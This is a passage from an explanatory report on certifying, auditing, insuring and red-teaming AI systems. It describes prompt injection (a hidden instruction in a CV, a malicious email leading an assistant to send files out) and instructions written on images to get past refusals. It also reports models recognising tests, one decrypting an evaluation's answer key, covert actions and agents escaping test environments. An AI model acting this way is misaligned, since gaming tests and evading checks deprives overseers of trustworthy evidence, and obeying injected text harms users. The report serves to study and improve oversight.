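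The team also tested a model that accepts both text and images. It usually refused illegal requests typed as text, but often complied when the team wrote the instructions on an image. No newer component would fix that. A developer can train the model to refuse such images, but the model's behaviour arises from billions of weights at once, and nobody can point to a faulty line of code. When testers find a prompt that produces a harmful answer, they often don't know how reliably it works, why it works or which other prompts would do the same.

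Prompt injection is the best-known case. Many engineers compare it to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types part of a database command into a web form and the database runs it. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against the comparison in a December 2025 blog post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Programmers can fix SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database can never treat the text as a command.

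A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. It receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Suppose a recruiter uses a model to score job applications, and one applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve the candidate. The model may follow that instruction. Developers can make the trick harder by marking the CV as data or training the model to give priority to the recruiter's instructions. But these measures add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make, so David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

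This weakens coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which is supposed to end with a patch and a test showing that the attack no longer works. A developer can block the wording that a researcher reports, but attackers can rephrase it in endless ways. Laws that assume patches exist have the same problem. Read literally, the Cyber Resilience Act's ban on products with known exploitable vulnerabilities could rule out any product in which a language model reads text from strangers and can act on it.

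The best response is to limit what a successful attack can achieve. David C recommends that a model processing text from someone have no more privileges than that person. Suppose an assistant reads incoming email and can also open its owner's files. A malicious email could make it send the files to a stranger. If ordinary software blocks access to the files while the assistant reads outside email, the same attack produces at worst a misleading summary. An inspector can check this limit much like any other access control. But the limit makes the assistant less useful, and David C concedes that language models may be unsuitable for some jobs.

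### Nothing complete to certify against

A certifier compares a product with a statement of what it should do. Engineers can write that statement in some detail for a firewall, but nobody can list the right response to every request made to a model that answers questions about anything.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a report for the security company Trail of Bits, traces the problem to how developers make models. Standards for safety-critical software assume that a careful design largely determines how a program behaves, whereas the design of a machine-learning model determines "only how it learns, but not what it will learn". Developers of general models also rarely say where the model is supposed to work. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements. The safety of a self-driving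 car also depends on where it is used, since a car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city. A model sold for every purpose has no defined conditions of use, so an assessor cannot narrow down the risks to examine.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) found no major AI framework, including the EU's AI Act, that states acceptable risk as a number. In aviation, by contrast, a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. The paper adds that nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure in software certified under DO-178, the industry's standard. This record does not cover mistakes in the specification. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software acted as specified, on false readings from a sensor.

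The Orange Book required mathematical proof for the designs of systems in its highest class, but exact proofs become impractical for neural networks with more than a few thousand neurons. Engineers have proved properties of smaller networks, such as a 300-neuron one for avoiding aircraft collisions.

One answer is to certify AI systems for specific uses. Khlaaf proposes writing down a system's purpose, users and operating conditions and assessing it separately for each intended use. A hospital could then have a model assessed only for summarising medical notes. The EU's AI Act partly works this way, since its high-risk duties apply to uses such as hiring. This approach helps the hospital more than it helps the regulator of a frontier developer, whose model will have thousands of uses.

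Levy and Perl propose that a regulator set an acceptable failure rate and a range of inputs. A statistical test would then check whether the system stays below that rate. On small networks, where the exact answer could be calculated, the test was off by less than 1 percent. It measures failures from random disturbances and explicitly excludes attacks, so a system could be certified this way and still be easy to manipulate.

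### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Without a proof, a tester has to test the model on a sample of requests. If the model fails at a rate *p*, and the tests are random and independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and 3,000 tests, that chance is about 5 percent. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 tests can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the model fails less than about once in 1,000 uses.

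That sounds reassuring until one multiplies it by the number of uses. A model with a million uses a day could still fail up to 1,000 times a day:

| Clean random tests | Failure rate ruled out, with 95 percent confidence | Failures still possible per day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | More than 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | More than 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | More than 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
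| 3 million | More than 1 in a million | 1 |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this arithmetic to eight widely used sets of safety tests. The largest had 2,100 questions, too few to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. But Kaur also objects to dismissing such tests. Seven of the eight were large enough to rule out a rate of 1 in 100, so a clean result is good evidence about common failures but poor evidence about the rare ones that matter for some harms.

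Real test questions are also not fully random or independent. Their writers often produce many variations on one template, and a model that handles one variation is likely to handle the rest. If each template has 25 variations and the results within a template are only slightly correlated (0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1), 3,000 questions carry about as much information as 880 independent ones. The table's figure of 1,000 possible failures a day then rises to about 3,400. The questions may not resemble real use either. Kaur compared two popular test sets with 9,089 real requests and found the test questions about three times as similar to each other as to the real requests. The test questions may be closer to what attackers type, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

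An attacker can choose requests deliberately and repeat the same one many times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them Anthropic researchers, found in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that many prompts a model nearly always refuses still work occasionally. If a prompt works once in 100 tries on average, a tester who sends it once will probably record a refusal, but an attacker who sends it 300 times has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

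The same study offers a partial remedy. The researchers estimated the probability that each prompt would produce a harmful answer, even when it was tiny, rather than only recording whether the model refused. They then looked at how quickly the highest probabilities rose as they added prompts. If the riskiest 1 in 1,000 prompts are much more dangerous than the riskiest 1 in 100, the trend gives some indication of how dangerous the riskiest 1 in 100,000 will be. When the researchers used 900 prompts to predict the results of 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The forecasts assume that later prompts resemble the tested ones, so they don't cover an attacker who invents a new approach.

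Skilled attackers working for the tester can provide stronger evidence than a fixed list of questions. In Kaur's illustrative example, a team's attacks succeed against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones, and a regulator thinks a new model is equally likely to be either. If the team attacks the model and fails, the chance that it is unsafe drops from 50 to 10 percent. Kaur calculates that a fixed test would need about 4,400 clean answers to provide as much evidence about a harm that occurs once in 1,000 uses. But if the team's attacks succeeded against 85 percent of safe models instead of 10 percent, its failure would lower the chance only to 40 percent. A regulator therefore needs to know how often the team succeeds against models already known to be safe or unsafe, and developers almost never report this.

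Sampling weakens certificates based on laboratory tests much more than it weakens expert penetration testing. Laboratories that graded operating systems had the same trouble with rare failures.

### Models that recognise a test

This arithmetic assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. AI models can break that assumption because they have learned to recognise tests without anyone programming them to. Ordinary software can break it too, but only if somebody writes the code for it, as Volkswagen's engineers did to cheat on emissions tests.

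*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 conversations and coding sessions and asked which came from tests and which from real use. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading companies scored higher than its predecessors.

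An AI model that recognizes it is being tested can look for the answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a test of 1,266 difficult web searches in which Claude Opus 4.6 twice concluded that it was being tested, identified the test and decrypted the answer key. It tried and failed to do this in 16 other cases.

Evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes models' behaviour more generally. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1 percent depending on the situation they believed they were in. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research on openly available models in which adding remarks about being tested to their written reasoning, or deleting them, had at most small effects on their answers. But in another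 experiment, similar changes affected how often models took covert actions. Models may also recognise a test without writing that they have.

Testers already treat this as a practical problem for the most capable models. Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and said that because the model recognised tests so often, "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment, according to Transformer, a news site on AI. A few days after the release, OpenAI added a similar warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that seeing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

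This difference weakens any audit or certificate that depends on behavioural tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses training by OpenAI and Apollo that reduced covert behaviour in tests but also made models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from the models recognising the tests.

Testers can make tests harder for models to recognise by using real material. Researchers at OpenAI have proposed taking real conversations, deleting the old model's last answer and having a new model write one in its place. Li and colleagues recommend that developers publish how recognisable each test is alongside its result. Readers could then give less weight to a perfect score on a test that every model recognises.

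### Harm without an attacker

Security analysts start by asking who might attack a system and how. This can miss harm that an AI system causes while nobody is attacking it. To look for such harm, Microsoft's team asked an image generator for pictures of secretaries and bosses without specifying their sex, ran each prompt 50 times, and counted how many it showed as men and as women. The team also studied how chatbots answer people in distress. Bullwinkel and colleagues think the same harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker deliberately elicits it.

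Rules written for break-ins can fail to cover harm that involves no break-in. California's breach law applies when an unauthorised person acquires data, and the Cyber Resilience Act's duty to report an exploited vulnerability applies when a malicious actor has exploited it. If an AI agent with valid access deletes a customer's records by mistake, neither condition is met. The agents that got out of test environments in 2026 also raised the problem of attacks with no human attacker.

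Responsibility can also depend on whether there was an attacker. Qi and colleagues suggest that an American court could hold a company liable if it released a model with no safeguards and the model caused harm. If the company had reasonable safeguards and a user bypassed them, the court might decide that the user, not the company, caused the harm. The company could also argue that no settled best practice exists for preventing such attacks. If the company avoided liability in this way, part of the externality would remain.

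On the other hand, some safeguards protect against both attacks and accidents. An agent that cannot delete records without a person's approval is safer whether an attacker has manipulated it or it has misunderstood its instructions. Safety training can prevent many accidents even if a determined attacker could bypass it. Safety rules can also fail to cover security. The US Food and Drug Administration already had safety rules for medical devices, but in 2014 it had to issue separate guidance to get manufacturers to consider cybersecurity, and Congress made this a legal requirement in 2022.

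### Weights that nobody can recall, and standards that age

Security rules often help people recover after a theft. A company can change a stolen password and a bank can cancel a stolen card, but an AI developer can't disable stolen model weights. The developer's updates, monitoring and bans on abusive users don't affect the thief's copy, and the thief can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. The same is true of weights that a developer publishes.

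Incident reports and fines are therefore weaker remedies for stolen weights than for most breaches. Leaked Social Security numbers can't be recalled either, but breach notices still help the people affected. A report of stolen weights could warn other developers how the thief got in. A stolen model also loses commercial value as better ones appear, but it remains just as capable of helping with a weapon. So rules should put more emphasis on preventing theft, which is where ordinary cybersecurity has the most to offer.

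The pace of AI development is a problem for standards and certificates. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) points out that a new model arrives every few months and can make earlier risk calculations obsolete. An Orange Book evaluation took two or three years, and a defence contractor's certificate lasts three years. A certificate for a model's behaviour could easily still be valid after the model has been replaced.

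Cybersecurity has had to adapt to rapid change too. Companies used to defend the edge of their network and trust whatever was inside it. Cloud computing and remote work made that edge hard to define, so many moved to "zero trust", in which the system checks every request wherever it comes from. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) recommends organising rules around lasting functions, such as access control, monitoring and clear responsibility. A list of forbidden prompts may be out of date within weeks, but a rule that two people must approve every copy of a model's weights applies whatever the model can do.

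### Where AI is easier to govern

Some differences make a regulator's job easier, such as the small number of frontier developers. If the US health department's 60 investigators inspected only the twelve companies whose safety frameworks METR lists, there would be five investigators for each company. This advantage does not apply to the many businesses that build products on the developers' models.

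Frontier developers can also afford scrutiny. A $5 million annual audit would cost far more than any assessment of a defence contractor, but less than 1 percent of revenue at any company above California's $500 million threshold. None of those companies is comparable to the small suppliers that the defence rules burdened so heavily.

Most leading developers also run their models on servers they control. They can therefore change a model for all its users at once, without the search for affected copies that followed the Log4j flaw, and can withdraw the model if the change doesn't work. They can also study how people actually use it. If a model is used a million times a day, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses happens about 100 times a day. A developer able to detect that failure could find it within hours, even though 3,000 tests would probably have missed it.

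Hosting a model also produces logs. OpenAI says that it monitors everything Astra does inside the company, including its written reasoning. Investigators of an ordinary breach rarely have such a record. The record is incomplete because, according to Transformer, Astra writes out less of its reasoning than earlier models did. Logs of customers' conversations are private and would be worth stealing. The developer loses all these advantages of hosting once somebody else has a copy of the weights.

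### How far the comparison with cybersecurity goes

Ee and colleagues make the most detailed case that cybersecurity is a good model for AI. They looked for a field with experience of defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection so that no single failure is disastrous. For example, in 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two nuclear bombs. Three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb failed, and the fourth, a low-voltage switch, prevented an explosion.

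Four layers of defense that each miss one attack in ten will together miss only one in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but one in ten if they all miss the same attacks. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami knocked out both emergency generators and several backup batteries. AI developers run a similar risk if they use one language model to screen the inputs of another, because the same wording may fool both. This is a good reason to include a layer that isn't a language model, such as a fixed limit on what an agent may do.

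Ee and colleagues prefer cybersecurity to nuclear safety as a template because cybersecurity, like AI, deals with changing systems, unknown weaknesses and determined adversaries. Nuclear reactors, by contrast, follow a few well-studied designs, and engineers can estimate how often a pump fails. When they applied cybersecurity frameworks to the AI companies' White House commitments of July 2023, Ee and colleagues found gaps in internal governance, pre-release reviews and monitoring after release. The comparison was useful for finding these gaps, even though it did not provide a way to test a model's behaviour.

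Bullwinkel and colleagues think that developers should try to make attacks cost more than they are worth instead of seeking perfect security. An attack that costs $10 and earns a criminal $1,000 will happen often. If repeated rounds of attack and repair raise the cost to $2,000, most criminals will look elsewhere. They expect prompt injection to become like buffer overflows, an old class of flaw in how programs use memory, which still exists but which better design has largely contained. Some of this is already happening, since OpenAI found Astra significantly harder to manipulate than its predecessor. But the argument works best for attackers who want money, because a terrorist or a hostile state may accept a cost that a criminal would not.

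SQL injection attacks became rare, but only after peaking around 2010, more than a decade after people first described the technique. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their software.

Another objection to borrowing from cybersecurity is that its rules would slow AI down. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director in the White House, and Bruce argue in *What AI Policy Can Learn From Cyber* (2025) that security rules pushed companies to invent better technology. Their examples include a federal law that made agencies monitor their systems continuously, California's breach law, and the government guidance and purchasing that helped spread zero trust. But they also say that cloud computing and remote work created the need for zero trust, so it is hard to tell how much policy contributed. The Orange Book is a counterexample,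 because its government criteria failed to create a market for highly secure systems.

Khlaaf is more worried that borrowed methods will give false comfort. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds. AI companies often use the same term for probing a model for harmful answers and then retraining it. That can be worth doing, but it doesn't test whether anyone would detect an attack in progress. The scores security teams give vulnerabilities are also subjective, even for ordinary software, and weren't designed to measure the harm a system does to others. Khlaaf would start with a safety assessment of the harm the system could do in a particular use, and treat attacks as one possible cause.

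Ee and colleagues and Khlaaf disagree less than they seem to. Ee and colleagues mainly address how a developer organises its defences, while Khlaaf addresses how anyone can judge what a system will do. A developer could use Ee and colleagues' approach to protect its model weights and Khlaaf's to decide where the model is safe to use. AI Frontiers similarly recommends drawing on cybersecurity to deal with adversaries and on environmental regulation to deal with harm to society.

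*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology and concluded that finding out why a successful policy would not transfer also teaches something useful. Ee and colleagues used nuclear safety in this way, keeping its principle that layers of defence should fail independently but not its methods for calculating how often hardware breaks.

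## 2023 to 2026: Certificates, insurance and outside auditors for AI companies

A hospital that buys an AI system can rarely test it thoroughly, so it relies on evidence from others. Since 2023, assessors and insurers have begun to offer certificates and insurance for AI, as they already did for cybersecurity, and a few nonprofits have started working inside the companies that build the most capable models.

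### What an ISO 42001 certificate covers

ISO 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI, with the same structure as ISO 27001. To get a certificate, an organisation writes an AI policy, assigns responsibility for carrying it out, assesses how its AI systems could affect people and records which of the standard's 38 suggested controls it uses. An auditor then checks that staff follow these procedures. The certificate lasts three years, with yearly checks.

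Suppose a company sells a chatbot that answers patients' questions about medicines. The auditor will ask who assessed the risk of a wrong dose, who approved the release and what happens when a patient complains, but doesn't have to test the chatbot's answers. If the chatbot gets one dose in 50 wrong, the company can still pass, provided it assessed that risk and its managers followed the company's rules when they accepted the risk.

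Khlaaf warned in 2023, when ISO 42001 was still a draft, that people often confuse risk management with risk assessment. Risk management is a continuous process for handling all of an organisation's risks. Risk assessment, one part of that process, is a systematic examination of a single system. An ISO 42001 certificate is evidence that a company makes such assessments, but a buyer can't learn the findings from it.

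Anthropic obtained an ISO 42001 certificate in January 2025, which is a reason to think it has procedures for managing AI risks and follows them.

A newer standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, also requires tests of the product. The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup, launched it in 2025. An auditor checks the controls of the company seeking certification, and testers attack its agent, for example by trying to make it reveal another customer's data. The company has to repeat the tests at least every three months to keep its certificate. AIUC also arranges insurance for agents that pass, so the test results can affect the price of cover.

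AIUC-1 therefore addresses two weaknesses of ISO 42001, since it covers how AI systems behave and requires testing more than once a year. The tests still cover only a sample of what users and attackers might type. The link with insurance should encourage strict testing only if whoever sets the tests also bears the losses, because an intermediary that earns a commission on each policy gains from accepting more customers.

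In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) expect insurers to use such standards to offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models. Two of the paper's many authors work for AIUC.

### What insurers will cover

Insurers wrote most business policies without AI in mind, so they may have to pay for losses caused by AI systems, a risk they never priced. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude generative AI losses from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion, which applies to any use of AI, for policies that protect company directors and professional firms. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked American regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans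 to use them yet.

Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject such requests quickly. A company that doesn't know whether its insurance policy covers AI can't decide whether to buy more cover. They also suggest that governments buying AI should require frontier developers to have insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

Other insurers do cover the performance of AI. Munich Re has done so since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, and insurers at Lloyd's launched a policy that pays when an AI tool performs worse than it did at the start. If a chatbot gave correct answers 95 percent of the time when the insurer assessed it, and this later falls to 85 percent, the policy can cover the resulting claims. It isn't meant to cover mistakes by a chatbot that was right only 85 percent of the time from the start. The insurer therefore has to measure the chatbot's performance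 before selling the policy. Cyber insurers seldom made comparable measurements in their early years.

Insurers have little claims history from which to price such policies. If 500 firms bought cover for a year and none made a claim, the true claim rate could still be as high as 0.6 percent a year, with 95 percent confidence. The expected annual cost of a policy that pays $10 million could then be anywhere from almost nothing to $60,000. More years of data would narrow the range if the risk stayed the same, but the firms will probably have replaced the AI model by then.

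A larger problem is that many customers depend on the same few models. If 1,000 firms each have a 1 percent chance a year of losing $1 million, and their losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will very rarely get more than 20. If all the firms use one model, and the 1 percent is the chance that it fails for everybody, the average cost is the same, but one year in a hundred brings claims of $1 billion. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of claims caused by one AI provider's mistake.

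Caps on payouts limit what insurance can do about the most capable models. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, and that some people familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. A month earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. An insurer that can lose at most $300 million has no financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost $1 billion or $100 billion.

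### Britain's plan for an assurance profession

Certificates and insurance both need people who can judge AI systems. A 2024 British government study counted 524 firms that supplied AI assurance in the country, but only 84 specialised in it. Anyone could offer the service, and customers had no good way to tell a competent provider from a poor one, so the lemons problem applies to assessors too.

In September 2025 the government published a roadmap for turning the work into a profession. It considered accrediting firms and certifying their methods, but judged the standards for both still too immature and preferred to begin with individuals. A consortium would write a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills assessors need, which could lead to professional certification or registration. The government also promised £11 million for developing new assurance methods.

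Starting with assessors' qualifications makes sense while nobody agrees on the right tests, but qualifications don't change who hires the assessor. The accountants who sign SOC 2 reports already had qualifications, a code of conduct and peer review when the Delve allegations appeared.

### A proposal for auditing frontier developers

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues published the most detailed plan for auditing frontier developers. In a frontier AI audit, as they define it, outsiders with secure access to non-public information rigorously check a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with relevant standards. Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organizations that do this kind of work, so they have an interest in its growth.

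Brundage and colleagues worry most that an auditor will assess something correctly but draw the wrong conclusion about the company as a whole. An auditor may test the public chatbot while employees use a more capable version with fewer restrictions. The company may loosen a filter a week after the test. Two components may be safe separately but dangerous together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat gains access to tools and works unsupervised for hours. The public service may have excellent security while the servers that store the model's weights have much less. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

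They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far others can rely on an audit:

| Level | Time | Main access | A possible conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; its written reasoning; a few internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
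| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to the model's internals; samples of training logs; records of decisions and computing use; interviews across departments | The company's own tests are reproducible, and it followed its release rules for this model | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; internal messages about safety; authority to examine anything | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Collusion; tampering with hardware or with the monitoring itself |
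| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; inspections at short notice; several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

In the earlier example, a developer promised to give no more than 100 people access to its weights and gave it to 120. At AAL-1 the auditor would probably read the policy and take the company's word. At AAL-2 the auditor could interview engineers and compare the policy with a sample of records, which might reveal the extra 20. If managers had deliberately kept those 20 out of the records, finding them would probably take an AAL-3 audit. At AAL-4 the auditors would also allow for the company having tampered with the logging system.

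The authors recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of the year. The two higher levels required technology that didn't yet exist, such as reliable ways to prove what a company's chips had been used for. The authors thought early investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

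According to the paper's very uncertain estimates, an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Frontier developers can afford this, but time and trust are harder to supply. Thieves could use an auditor who can see everything to reach a company's secrets. The paper suggests that auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices, and that different people see different secrets.

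### Paying the auditor

If AI companies pay their own auditors, they will recreate the conflict of interest that weakens cybersecurity audits. Brundage and colleagues draw mainly on financial auditing, where the collapses of Enron and Wirecard showed the danger of depending on a few large clients. AI auditors would be especially exposed to this danger because there are few frontier developers. An auditor with five clients paying $1 million each would lose a fifth of its income if one left.

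The paper's remedies get stricter at higher levels. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. The paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. It calls for urgent work on other ways to fund audits. One possibility is a levy on all developers, with a public body choosing each company's auditor.

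Other industries supplied different lessons. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed the danger of a regulator delegating too much checking to the manufacturer. After the Chinese milk scandal of 2008, buyers distrusted careful producers as well as guilty ones. Careful companies therefore have a reason to want their rivals audited. Financial auditing has an "expectations gap" because the public believes an audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less. Stating an assurance level on every report is meant to close that gap.

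The paper favors private auditors under public supervision because most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists. Schoemaker reached a similar view about government purchases of AI.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, thinks people are discussing AI audits as if the science were further along than it is. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies report results on tests of alignment (whether a model's aims match its developer's), but training may only have taught the model to do well on those tests. A financial auditor compares accounts with established rules, whereas an AI auditor who calls a model "low risk" is often giving an expert opinion. Cotra wants the evidence published so that other researchers can dispute it.

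Cotra's objection applies strongly to judgements about a model's aims, but only weakly to the figure of 120 people with access to the weights, which an auditor can check by counting.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators used to test a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is no longer enough. First, a model may do harm inside the company long before release. Second, much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an evaluator can't see from outside. Third, models increasingly recognise tests. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it sells AI monitoring software and works as an embedded evaluator, an assessor with access close to that of staff. Even so, its first two points are hard to dispute.

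METR tried a form of deeper access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR needed the companies' approval before disclosing any non-public information.

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to go further and give evaluators employee-like access. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators station inside banks. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work on these terms. The company wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

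The six members of the METR team have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR publishes its own conclusions and that Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

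OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-level access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors for its pilot. The pilot appears much more restrictive than Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to that of an employee.

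The published terms allow a fairly close comparison of two of the arrangements:

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | METR takes no payment | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and desks |
| Access | Employee-like use of internal tools and systems | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and records of past runs |
| Who decides on more access | METR starts with broad access | OpenAI, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused |
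| What the company can keep out | Certain sensitive information | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Who publishes | METR, without a company veto | Transluce, after OpenAI has seen the report |

METR accepts no payment for any of its risk assessments, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest but means that donors have to fund the work. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that companies have given it access to their models and free use of them, so its evaluators still need the companies' goodwill.

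The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most important limit on Transluce, because Apollo's case for embedded evaluators rests largely on the danger from models that a company uses internally before release. Transluce will give a complete report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes there. The committee can act on findings about internal models, but outsiders will have to trust that it does.

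Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

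METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. OpenAI chose the run, and METR sets its own priorities within it. METR had already tested OpenAI's internal monitoring of AI agents, and in October it reported gaps.

Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. This work may well make the models safer, but it isn't an audit.

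By the standards of Brundage and colleagues, Transluce's six-week assessment is closest to AAL-1, with some of the documents expected at AAL-2. METR's position at Anthropic is nearer to AAL-2. None of OpenAI's four assessors is assigned to check whether a spy or an employee could steal the model weights, although established audit methods suit that task best.

### METR contradicts Anthropic

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks from its models. Its August 2026 report acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but put the gain at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's staff also read the private version, which was less certain. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could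 plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

On 5 November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but disagreed about its early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Five days later Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

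METR had access to both a public report and the private one, so it was able to find that the public report was worded more confidently, and to publish that finding. Testing Claude from outside could not have revealed the difference.

The public still can't check most of METR's reasoning. In a broader study released the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the staff involved judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That reason is legitimate, since publishing the details might speed up the race that worries both organisations, but it could also be used to withhold almost anything embarrassing about a company's research. METR partly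 made up for the redactions by publishing a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

METR had already disagreed with Anthropic in May, when it published a review which found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, along with an updated review that took account of planned changes to the report (METR, 2026). METR had weaker rights at that stage. As late as October, when METR reviewed another part of the August report, Anthropic could veto publication altogether, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic removed nothing from that review, but when a company has a veto, readers can't know whether evaluators wrote other reviews that were never published.

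### Captured auditors and scarce experts

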